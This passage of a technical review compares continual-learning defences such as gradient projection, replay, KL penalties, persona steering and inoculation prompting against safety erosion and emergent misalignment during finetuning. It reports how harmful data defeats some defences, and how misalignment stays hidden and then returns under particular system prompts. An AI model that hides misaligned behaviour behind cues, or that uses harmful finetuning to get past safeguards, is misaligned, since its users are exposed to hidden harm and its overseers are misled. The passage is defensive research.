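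In the two-weight example, the old gradient is zero at the starting point, so projection changes nothing and the first step raises both weights equally. Once a and b are both slightly above zero, the old gradient points along (1, 0.01), while plain gradient descent on the new task would move along (1, 1). Removing the part along (1, 0.01) leaves about (−0.01, 0.99), so the step changes mostly b, which hardly affects the old task. With η = 0.1, training ends near (0.03, 0.97). The new loss there is zero and the old loss is about 0.05, compared with an old loss of 1.26 after plain gradient descent.

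This works only because the first step is not corrected. The old loss is zero only at the starting point, so a strict rule against any increase in it would have prevented all learning.

### Protecting outputs instead of losses

The vanishing gradient is a general problem because a well-trained model is near a minimum of its old loss. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* that the gradient of the loss on an example is the gradient of the model's outputs multiplied by the model's error. When the error is close to zero, so is the loss gradient, even if the outputs are very sensitive to the weights.

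The one-weight model of refusal has the same problem. Its refusal score is w, and its loss on a refusal has slope −(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal. A request it refuses 99% of the time contributes a slope of magnitude 0.01 to an average gradient, while one it refuses half the time contributes 0.5. A method like A-GEM would mostly protect the refusals the model was already bad at. The slope of the score itself is 1 for both requests.

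Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) therefore stores gradients of the model's outputs. After training on the old task, it computes the gradient of the correct answer's logit for each of a sample of old examples. It makes these gradients perpendicular to one another, then removes the component along each of them from every new-task gradient. Unlike GEM, it does this whether or not the new task conflicts with the old one, so it also blocks changes that would have helped. Once it has stored the gradients, it no longer needs the old examples.

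Farajtabar and colleagues trained a small network on five digit recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and stored 200 gradients per task. Final accuracy on the first task was 60.6% with plain training, 64.5% with elastic weight consolidation, 79.5% with OGD and 85.5% with A-GEM. A network trained on all the tasks together scored 93.2%.

We can apply OGD to the two-weight example by treating the old loss as the squared error of two outputs, √10·a and √0.1·b, which should both be zero. If we protect both outputs, OGD rules out every direction of change and the model can't learn anything. If we protect only the more sensitive output, √10·a, then b can still change, and training ends at (0, 1) with a new loss of zero and an old loss of 0.05. We therefore have to choose which directions are sensitive enough to protect, and that choice determines how much the model can still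 learn.

OGD's stored gradients are computed at the end of the old task, and they become less accurate as the weights move. Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates made the method worse for this reason. Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that OGD resists forgetting in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealized setting where output gradients stay constant during training. They also found that changes in these gradients limit how well OGD works in practice.

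### Protecting whole layers

Each gradient that OGD stores has one entry per model weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes per entry, one gradient takes up 14 gigabytes, so storing 200 of them would be impractical. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, found a much smaller way to represent the directions to protect.

Their method, GPM, uses the fact that the gradient for a layer's weight matrix W on one example is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal passed back to it. Every update to W is therefore built from the inputs the layer has received. After the old task, GPM does the following for each layer:

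1. Run a sample of old examples through the network and collect the layer's inputs in a matrix.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of these inputs.
3. Keep just enough directions to account for a chosen share of the total, and store them as the columns of a matrix M.

During the new task, GPM replaces each gradient ∇W with ∇W − ∇W M Mᵀ. If an old input lies entirely within the span of the stored directions, the layer's output for that input stays exactly the same. This holds for steps of any size, so GPM can use higher learning rates than OGD. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, GPM stores 4,096 numbers per direction, while OGD stores 16.8 million per gradient.

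In practice GPM leaves out the weaker directions, so some interference remains. Peng and colleagues found that new-task updates align with the old task's most sensitive directions. In their tests, projection methods like GPM reduced this alignment from about 1,000 times the random level to about 100 times. They attribute the remaining alignment to the error signal δ, which passes backward through the same low-rank weight matrices. GPM constrains which inputs an update responds to, but not which of the layer's outputs it changes.

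Their fix, backGP, applies a second projection on the output side. On a benchmark of 100 kinds of object split into 20 tasks, GPM with a penalty that discourages low-rank weights lost an average of 14.9 points of accuracy on earlier tasks. Adding backGP reduced the loss to 0.4 points and raised final accuracy from 77.6% to 89.8%, although the network learned each new task slightly less well. These experiments used image networks, and nobody has shown that a chat model's refusals weaken for the same reason.

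### Removing opposition to safety during finetuning

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) presents a projection method for companies that finetune models on customer data, some of which may be harmful. The company keeps a small set of harmful requests, 100 by default. At each step, SafeGrad computes a task gradient on the customer's data and a safety gradient on these requests. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the task gradient, as A-GEM would. It then adds the safety gradient to the result. The safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model's outputs, so SafeGrad also penalizes changes in the model's outputs on the harmful requests.

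The main test finetuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 sentiment classification examples, some of them replaced with harmful requests and answers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), as judged by a safety classifier.

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary finetuning | Safety examples mixed in | SafeGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

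SafeGrad kept the rate near 4% throughout but lowered task accuracy by about half a point. It used almost four times as much memory and computing time as ordinary finetuning. Mixing in safety examples worked just as well when little of the data was harmful, but much less well as the harmful share grew.

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the projection, because the main comparisons do not include a version with the KL penalty and no projection. With 20% harmful data, a version of SafeGrad that used ordinary training on refusals instead of the KL loss had an ASR of 11.7%, compared with 4.4% for the full method and 32.7% for mixing in safety examples. With only ten safety examples, the ASR was 4.6% with the KL loss and 31.5% with training on refusals. So the choice of safety loss matters a lot, as it did when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared score matching with supplied refusals.

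Yi and colleagues also measured the cosine of the angle between the task and safety gradients, which is negative when the two conflict.

| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Even on entirely harmful data, the opposing part of the gradient is small. At a cosine of −0.16, it is 16% as long as the whole gradient, and projecting it out shortens the gradient by only about 1.3%. On harmless data, the average cosine is slightly positive, so SafeGrad would usually have nothing to remove, though some batches may still conflict. Yet finetuning on harmless data can weaken refusals substantially. Either this cosine doesn't capture how the damage happens, or the damage starts later in training.

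The small cosine is weak evidence that harmless updates don't affect safety at all. Two random directions among ten million trainable weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0003, so 0.02 is far more overlap than chance would produce. The cosine was also measured against a single average safety gradient, while refusals may depend on many directions that averaging hides.

### Projecting a finished update

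*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and Yu, 2024) projects the LoRA weight updates for selected layers, rather than each gradient, onto a subspace associated with safety alignment. After finetuning on purely malicious data, models treated this way were about as safe as the original model. When the data mixed harmless and malicious examples, the method reduced the harm while preserving performance on the intended task.

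Correcting an update after training is convenient, but the model isn't trained further to compensate for what was removed. In the two-weight example, plain training ends at (0.5, 0.5). Removing the movement in a gives (0, 0.5), with an old loss of 0.01 and a new loss of 0.125. Averaging the old and new weights gave the same new loss but an old loss of 0.32, so projection is clearly better if we know which direction to remove. But protecting a throughout training would have let b continue to 1, where the new loss is zero.

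Everything depends on finding the right subspace, and SafeLoRA's results were uneven in the tests by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado.

### Protecting capabilities during safety training

Safety training can itself cause forgetting. A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may get worse at following instructions or recalling facts, a loss known as the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the tax as the drop in a model's score on general benchmarks after safety training. The paper treats general ability as the old task and safety as the new one, the reverse of what happens when a customer finetunes a chat model.

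Their method, OGPSA, uses a small set of reference examples for each ability to protect. The main tests used two sets of about 200 examples each, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. OGPSA computes a loss gradient for each set, makes these gradients perpendicular to each other, and then subtracts the safety gradient's component along each one. It recomputes the reference gradients every few steps, using new batches and the current weights. Sun and colleagues prove that the corrected step improves safety as fast as any step that leaves the reference losses unchanged to first order.

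The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B chat models, trained on safety data first with supervised finetuning and then with direct preference optimization. The table shows scores on harmful requests (StrongREJECT, where higher is safer here), difficult factual questions (SimpleQA) and instruction following (IFEval).

| Model and training | Safety | Facts | Instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
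| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 |
| Safety training | 95.5 | 0.5 | 51.9 |
| Safety training with general data mixed in | 73.2 | 3.5 | 56.9 |
| Safety training with OGPSA | 97.1 | 3.0 | 64.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B, original | 56.6 | 1.9 | 67.3 |
| Safety training | 99.9 | 0.3 | 43.3 |
| Safety training with general data mixed in | 75.7 | 4.1 | 59.2 |
| Safety training with OGPSA | 94.5 | 3.3 | 57.7 |

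On Qwen, OGPSA almost eliminated the loss in instruction following without reducing safety on this benchmark. On Llama, it prevented about 60% of the loss but made the model somewhat less safe. Llama's safety score on WildChat requests was 45.8 with OGPSA and 59.4 without it.

The headline result is weaker evidence than the results on instruction following. Sun and colleagues report that the "average gain" over the original model rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. This figure averages the relative changes on ten benchmarks, so benchmarks with very low scores can dominate it. The change in Qwen's SimpleQA score, from 0.5% to 3.0%, accounts for 7.5 of its 8.8 extra points. For Llama, SimpleQA contributed 15.8 points, more than the whole improvement. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual benchmarks.

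OGPSA also did better than GPM in Sun and colleagues' supervised finetuning of Qwen. The instruction-following score was 57.3 with no protection, 61.9 with GPM and 63.0 with OGPSA. Training took 1 hour 49 minutes with ordinary finetuning, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and just over 4 hours with general data mixed in.

The choice of reference examples affected which abilities the model kept. With preference training alone, Qwen scored 1.6 on the factual questions. Protecting only helpfulness raised the score to 1.9, and protecting only truthfulness raised it to 3.2. A developer could reverse the roles and protect refusals while a customer finetunes the model, but Sun and colleagues did not test this. Reversing the roles would also bring back the problem OGD was meant to solve, because loss gradients are close to zero on refusals the model already gives reliably.

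### Why a safe start may not last

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that projection methods address only the beginning of the problem. The paper starts from the intuition that harmless finetuning should be safe. If safety depends on d directions in a model with n weights, then on average a fraction d/n of a random update's squared length lies in those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions and 7 billion weights, that is one part in 7 million.

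Real updates are not random. Springer and colleagues suggest that finetuning may start out nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then curve into them. They describe three conditions under which this must happen:

- Safety depends on a small number of directions with high curvature.
- The first finetuning gradient is almost perpendicular to those directions.
- The curvature of the new task's loss turns later gradients toward them, which the paper calls curvature coupling.

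A variation on the two-weight example meets all three. The old loss is 5a², so only a matters to the old task, and the new loss is ½(b − 1)² + ½(a − b)². At (0, 0), the new gradient is (0, −1), so training at first raises only b. The second term of the new loss penalizes any gap between the weights, so as b rises, training raises a too. After a short training time t (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps), b is about t and a is about t²/2. The old loss is then about 1.25t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

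The general argument follows the same steps. Let g be the new task's gradient at the start and H its Hessian there. For small steps, the weights move by approximately

Δθ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g.

The second condition means that the first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second term's component in those directions grows as t². Damage is roughly quadratic in movement along those directions, so it grows as t⁴. Its leading term is at least γ²t⁴/8, where γ is the strength of the coupling, weighted by the Fisher information. This could explain why refusals seem stable at first and then fail quickly.

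### How strong is the argument?

The second condition may be wrong. Peng and colleagues found strong alignment with the old task's sensitive directions at the first step of the new task. Damage then grows as t² from the start, which is much worse than t⁴ for short training times. Their networks were small and mostly classified images, so language models could still behave as Springer and colleagues suppose. SafeGrad's near-zero cosines are loosely consistent with this possibility, as is Reddy and colleagues' finding that gradients on insecure code became linked to harmful conversation only during finetuning.

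The t⁴ result also applies only to short training times, which real finetuning may soon exceed. It has a lower time limit too, because any small initial overlap contributes a term proportional to t, which can cancel the drift at first. The stated bound on damage also has an error term that can grow as t³, which exceeds t⁴ when t is small enough. The result therefore requires the cubic term to be negligible, which the three conditions do not guarantee.

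A more serious gap is that Springer and colleagues did not measure curvature coupling, because doing so for a large model takes too much compute. They prove that safety must degrade if coupling is present, so "structurally inevitable" applies only to models and tasks that meet the proof's conditions. In their experiments, finetuning Llama-3.2-3B with LoRA on dialogue summaries or math changed its harmfulness score only from 1.11 to 1.10 on a five-point scale.

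The experiments tested other parts of the theory, including the claim that safety depends on few directions. The researchers compressed each block of weights to 4,096 dimensions and estimated Fisher matrices from 100 safe answers. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, as predicted. But if each answer contributed one gradient, each matrix could have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, regardless of the model.

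They then calculated an overlap score, ΔθᵀFΔθ, from the compressed weight changes of each finetuned model. The score is twice the quadratic estimate of damage used throughout continual learning. The table shows how harmful Llama-3.2-3B's answers to 520 harmful requests were after finetuning on some of the datasets.

| Finetuning data | Full finetuning | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
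| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random math problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient matching | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

In full finetuning, the overlap score was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage. The exception was the Alpaca selection, whose score did not clearly separate it from the mild datasets. It was the only damaging dataset without bad advice or openly harmful answers, so the score did worst on the kind of damage the theory is meant to explain.

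With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm, so it is not yet a dependable warning for the many customers who use LoRA. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA's intruder dimensions may make the original Fisher matrix unreliable, or that coupling may matter more under LoRA. Computing the score also requires the finished weight changes, so it can flag a model before anyone tests its refusals but cannot screen a dataset before training.

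### Does refreshing the protected directions help?

The t⁴ theorem describes ordinary gradient descent, without any projection. If we remove the a component from every gradient in the variation above, the weight a stays at zero no matter how large that component is, and the old loss never rises. However, the model learns the new task less well, because b stops at 0.5 with a new loss of 0.25. Curvature in the new task's loss is therefore not enough to raise the old loss when we apply the projection at every step.

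OGD can fail if the sensitive directions change during finetuning. The earlier model with a refusal score of 4.6 − uv is an extreme case. At u = v = 0, the gradient of the score is zero, so OGD would have no direction to protect and would not stop both weights from rising. If OGD recomputed the gradient once both weights were slightly above zero, it would identify the direction (1, 1) and block any further equal rise. Springer and colleagues say that projection fails unless it keeps tracking the sensitive directions.

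Sun and colleagues tested how much refreshing matters by varying how often OGPSA recomputed its reference gradients during preference training of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Refresh | Safety | Facts | Instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.5 | 59.9 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.4 | 63.4 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 2.9 | 61.9 |
| Never | 65.1 | 1.5 | 60.8 |
| No projection | 63.6 | 1.6 | 63.2 |

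Without refreshing, the protection of factual recall disappeared. This fits the idea that fixed directions become outdated, and suggests that refreshing them solves much of the problem. But each refresh also draws a new batch of reference examples, so part of the benefit may come from covering more examples. Instruction following, however, showed no clear trend, and general knowledge was highest without refreshing.

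Refreshing the protected directions doesn't restore refusals the model has already lost, because the projection only protects the model as it is at the latest refresh. A KL penalty toward the original model would push the finetuned model back toward refusing, which is a good reason to combine the penalty with projection, as SafeGrad does. Even with refreshing, projection is exact only for plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so a gradient perpendicular to the protected directions can produce a step that isn't perpendicular to them.

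Finally, a developer who refreshes the directions needs suitable reference examples throughout training. This loses the advantage that OGD and GPM had over replay, which was that they could discard the old data after computing which directions to protect.

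## Which methods hold up when tested side by side?

The experiments described so far used different models, datasets and safety tests, so it is hard to rank the methods. Two studies each compared many methods under the same conditions, one on safety erosion and the other on emergent misalignment.

### Safety erosion in LLaMA2-7B

Alssum and colleagues did their own safety training on the pretrained LLaMA2-7B, using 10,000 examples from WildJailbreak. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful. They then finetuned the model with LoRA on grade-school math, sentiment classification or Python code. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three collections of harmful requests, followed by the score on the new task, both in percent.

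| Method | Math | Sentiment | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary finetuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Merging (MagMax) | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
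| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

For each weight, MagMax compares the change made by safety training with the change made by finetuning and keeps the larger one. Refresh Learning replays old examples and adds a brief unlearning step before training on each batch.

The last three methods in the table use stored safety examples during finetuning, and all kept the ASR below 2% on every task. They needed only 250 examples for math and sentiment and 500 for code, or 5% of the task data. The sentiment results are little help in ranking the methods, because ordinary finetuning did little damage on that task.

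Elastic weight consolidation did badly on both math and code. On math it left most of the damage in place, seemingly because the penalty was too weak. On code it prevented most of the damage, but the penalty seems to have been too strong, since the model solved only 8.5% of the problems, compared with 20.7% after ordinary finetuning.

Alssum and colleagues report no repeat runs, so small differences in the table mean little. The math test had 500 questions, so a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. On code, DER and ordinary finetuning differ by three problems out of 164.

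The design also favors replay. The stored examples came from the same dataset used to train the model to refuse, so they represented the old task about as well as any small sample could. Someone finetuning a released chat model has no such sample. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results ease this concern somewhat, since they used a public dataset with released models and DER still kept the ASR near its original level. For Mistral, however, that level was about 50%. DER's strong result under the present design is partly due to the model having good behavior to preserve.

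### Harmful examples in the customer's data

Alssum and colleagues then replaced part of the customer's data with harmful requests and compliant answers. They also added Lisa to the comparison, an existing defense that alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data. These are the ASRs after finetuning on math.

| Method | No harmful data | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
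| Ordinary finetuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

Alssum and colleagues attribute A-GEM's decline to the direct conflict between the harmful examples and the stored refusals. But SafeGrad, which also uses projection, remained effective when a different model was finetuned on data that was 25% harmful. This is probably because SafeGrad adds a safety gradient, which can repair damage that gets past the projection, while A-GEM can only block harmful steps.

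Their version of Learning without Forgetting penalizes changes in the model's last hidden state (its internal activity just before it computes the output scores) on the customer's own data. On a harmful example, this penalty favors the model's original refusal, while the ordinary loss trains it to comply. The ordinary loss evidently had the stronger effect once a fifth of the data was harmful. The 10% result needs some caution because the method's ASRs with clean data and with 10% harmful data are identical to the decimal on all three tasks, which would be an unlikely coincidence. If this is a reporting error, the method may have started to fail at a lower share of harmful data than the table suggests.

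Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only with 10% harmful data and for three of the protective methods. After math finetuning, the model refused 3.0% of harmless requests with Learning without Forgetting, 14.4% with DER and 18.0% with Lisa, compared with 1.3% after ordinary finetuning. DER's memory held only harmful requests, which could explain its higher rate. But without the safety-trained model's rate before finetuning, we can't tell whether DER raised over-refusal or preserved it.

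With DER, attack success rates were 7.1% for Mistral-7B and 4.0% for Gemma-2B, compared with 12.5% and 11.1% with Learning without Forgetting. Learning without Forgetting also lowered Mistral's math score from 49.8% to 36.6%, while DER lowered it only to 48.2%. Some of the protection from Learning without Forgetting therefore seems to come from preventing the model from learning.

### Emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5

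Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared methods on Qwen2.5 chat models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2026, first released in August 2025). They finetuned each model on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples per dataset.

They measured general and in-domain misalignment. General misalignment is the share of misaligned answers to 24 open-ended questions, which are the original study's eight questions in three formats each. In-domain misalignment is the share of misaligned answers to new questions like those in the training data. A good method should lower general misalignment but leave in-domain misalignment high, since the in-domain score measures whether the model still learned what the data taught. The table averages the results over the four datasets.

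| Method | 7B general | 7B in-domain | 32B general | 32B in-domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| Activation matching (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 36.0% | not tested | not tested |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| 5% random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 5.2% | 41.2% |
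| 5% selected examples | 2.3% | 36.4% | 11.3% | 41.5% |
| 5% selected examples, no refusals | 1.0% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 40.7% |

The best interleaving method cut general misalignment by an average of 94% in the 7B model and about 87% in the 32B model. Each figure comes from one run per dataset, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Kaczér and colleagues found that activation matching had almost no effect, even when they made the penalty a hundred times stronger. It didn't interfere with in-domain learning either, which suggests that the penalty was too weak across the whole range they tried. The result is therefore poor evidence that matching activations can't work.

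The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by more than 90% but also cut in-domain misalignment roughly in half. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the harmful training data, so it directly opposed learning the answers in that data.

To see whether the KL penalty would also block harmless learning, they trained the 7B model on arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped. For example, a plus sign meant multiplication. Ordinary finetuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three swapped versions. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before finetuning. None of the other methods had this problem.

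The model could still learn some unfamiliar tasks with the penalty. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, it scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty seems to block learning when a task contradicts what the model already does, as swapping the operators does. A provider that applied the penalty to every customer's finetuning would therefore fail some customers completely. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding by Soligo's team that misalignment spreads again after a little further training without the penalty.

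### Selecting examples by perplexity gap

The interleaved examples came from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a public dataset of requests and answers. To find the most useful ones, Kaczér and colleagues finetuned several models to be misaligned, on datasets other than the one they were about to test. They then measured how well the aligned and misaligned models predicted each candidate answer.

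The measure is the average loss per token, L, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Each example gets the score

s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where L_mis is the average over the misaligned models. A high score means that the answer is much less likely from a misaligned model than from an aligned one, so training on it should oppose the shift toward misalignment.

The small constant ε prevents very predictable answers from dominating the ranking. Suppose a short answer has losses of 0.01 and 0.05. Without ε it would score 4, even though the losses differ by only 0.04. With ε = 0.1 it scores 0.36, while an answer with losses of 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.5.

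Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals, and training on them made the models give more incoherent answers to general questions. The final version of the method therefore discards any answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" among its first ten words. Discarding refusals made the most difference in the 32B model, where general misalignment was 11.3% with them and 4.5% without them.

In the 7B model, selecting examples instead of sampling them randomly mainly improved coherence. With 20% added data, about 30% of the model's general answers were incoherent when the examples were random, compared with 13% when they were selected without refusals. Random prompts worked nearly as well when the original model wrote the answers, with 14% incoherent, which is another case where on-policy data caused less collateral damage. In the 32B model, selected examples were barely better than random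 ones at 5% added data.

Selection adds little compute for a provider that serves many customers. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, while 100 finetuning runs take about 80 hours.

### Persona-vector steering

Runjin Chen's team, working outside continual learning, proposed persona-vector steering in 2025 to stop finetuning from changing a chosen character trait. The developer asks a model the same questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) and averages its internal activity over each set of answers. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages at one layer. The developer adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activity throughout finetuning and stops when training ends.

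Steering a model toward a trait during finetuning can keep it from learning that trait. Suppose that fitting the training data takes 3 units of activity in the evil direction. Ordinary finetuning changes the weights until they produce all 3. If the developer supplies those 3 units by steering, the weights don't have to change, and the activity returns to zero when the steering stops.

Steering gave the lowest general misalignment in both models, but the models learned less from the data. In the 32B model, in-domain misalignment fell from 64% to 3% for medical advice and from 31% to 1% for legal advice. It fell much less for insecure code, from 57% to 46%.

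Steering failed in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on math with GRPO and averaged the results over three runs. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without steering, but stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% with strong steering. This is probably because the steered model has to generate its own training answers, and if hardly any are correct, there is little to reinforce. The model still learned with a KL penalty (88%), interleaved examples (91%) or inoculation prompting (91%). The experiment measured only math accuracy, so we don't know how well any of the methods would prevent misalignment in reinforcement learning.

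Steering can also cause off-target changes. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered three models while finetuning them on data that taught them to hallucinate or to flatter users. Steering against hallucination lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. But the models still hallucinated at least 70% of the time when tested for it, so steering changed refusals more than the trait it targeted.

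Those changes improved safety, but steering against flattery had mixed effects. In Llama, the attack success rate rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the final rate on HarmBench matched the starting rate, but compliance with unsafe requests on a second benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores barely changed in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only capability would have missed these shifts in safety. Each result comes from a single run.

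### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting works like persona steering, but uses an instruction instead of a vector. During finetuning, every example includes a prompt that asks for the unwanted behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The developer removes the prompt afterwards.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the idea in *Inoculation Prompting* using math answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training data, GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals but still answered in English. The "evil" prompt greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow behavior.

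They suggest that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so the model is under less pressure to change its behavior in general. Their controls support this. A prompt that mentioned a subtle error in the code worked, while a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors failed. The same explanation fits the teaching control in the insecure-code study, where the user's request accounts for the flawed answer.

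Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts which draw out more of the bad behavior before training usually suppress it better afterwards. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. If the smaller Qwen model follows an instruction to be evil less readily, that would explain why inoculation cut its general misalignment by only 42%, compared with 80% in the 32B model. Wording can also matter a great deal. In a sycophancy test, one prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

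Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may not depend on what the prompt asks for. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that a fixed but irrelevant training prompt can also keep a behavior from appearing when the prompt is absent, because the model learns to behave that way only when it sees the prompt. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt many times weakened this link and often restored wanted behavior, but usually restored some of the unwanted behavior too.

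### Misalignment that returns with a cue

If training ties bad behavior to a prompt, a similar prompt might bring the behavior back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil" inoculation prompt. The model became misaligned again under harmless system prompts, including one that called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

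*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behavior when the model's internal representation of them is closer to that of the inoculation prompt. Measuring this similarity could help developers choose which prompts to test. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar weakness in a variant of the method that teaches the model a new token to mark bad behavior. Negating the prompt often still triggered that behavior.

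The teaching control has the same weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on it almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but did so 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar educational framing. In GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

On-policy training also helps with inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they reused that exact prompt with general questions, 11.6% of answers were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. Training on reasoning as well as answers reduced the rate further in DeepSeek-V3.1. These effects may partly explain why Anthropic found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its own reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers and reasoning.

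Data mixing, the most successful approach in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. With only 20% insecure code, the rate with that prompt was still 22.3%. When they trained on 10,000 ordinary conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, the rate with the same prompt was only 0.41%.

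This is a serious limitation of the 94% figure because Kaczér and colleagues relied mainly on questions unrelated to the training data. A model that gave hostile answers only to questions with a medical or legal theme could have scored well. Their selected examples might prevent this better than the ordinary conversations in the GPT-4o experiment, but nobody has tested that.

### Comparing the rankings

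Mixing in good examples is the only approach that did well in both comparisons, and about 5% was enough in each. The comparison by Kaczér and colleagues is a fairer test of what a customer could achieve, because they started with released chat models and did not have the original training data.

However, the two studies mixed in very different examples. Alssum and colleagues replayed refusals, while Kaczér and colleagues got their best results by removing refusals and keeping ordinary helpful answers. Refusals that prevent safety erosion may therefore do little against emergent misalignment. Ordinary helpful answers are also likely to do little against safety erosion, since they give a model no practice at refusing.

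Penalties computed on the customer's data had less consistent results. Matching hidden states worked well against safety erosion, but matching activations with LDIFS did nothing against emergent misalignment. The methods are similar, so the strength of the penalty may explain much of the difference. Alssum and colleagues' penalty was strong enough to reduce Mistral's math score by 13 points, while the LDIFS penalty was too weak to affect learning. Alssum and colleagues also matched only the last hidden state, which directly determines the output, while LDIFS applied its penalty to every fifth layer.

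The KL penalty shows the opposite pattern. It prevented most emergent misalignment, but in the experiments by Bach and colleagues it barely reduced safety erosion. Emergent misalignment comes from learning the answers in the dataset, so a penalty on those same examples acts on the cause, whereas safety erosion appears on prompts that the penalty never covers.

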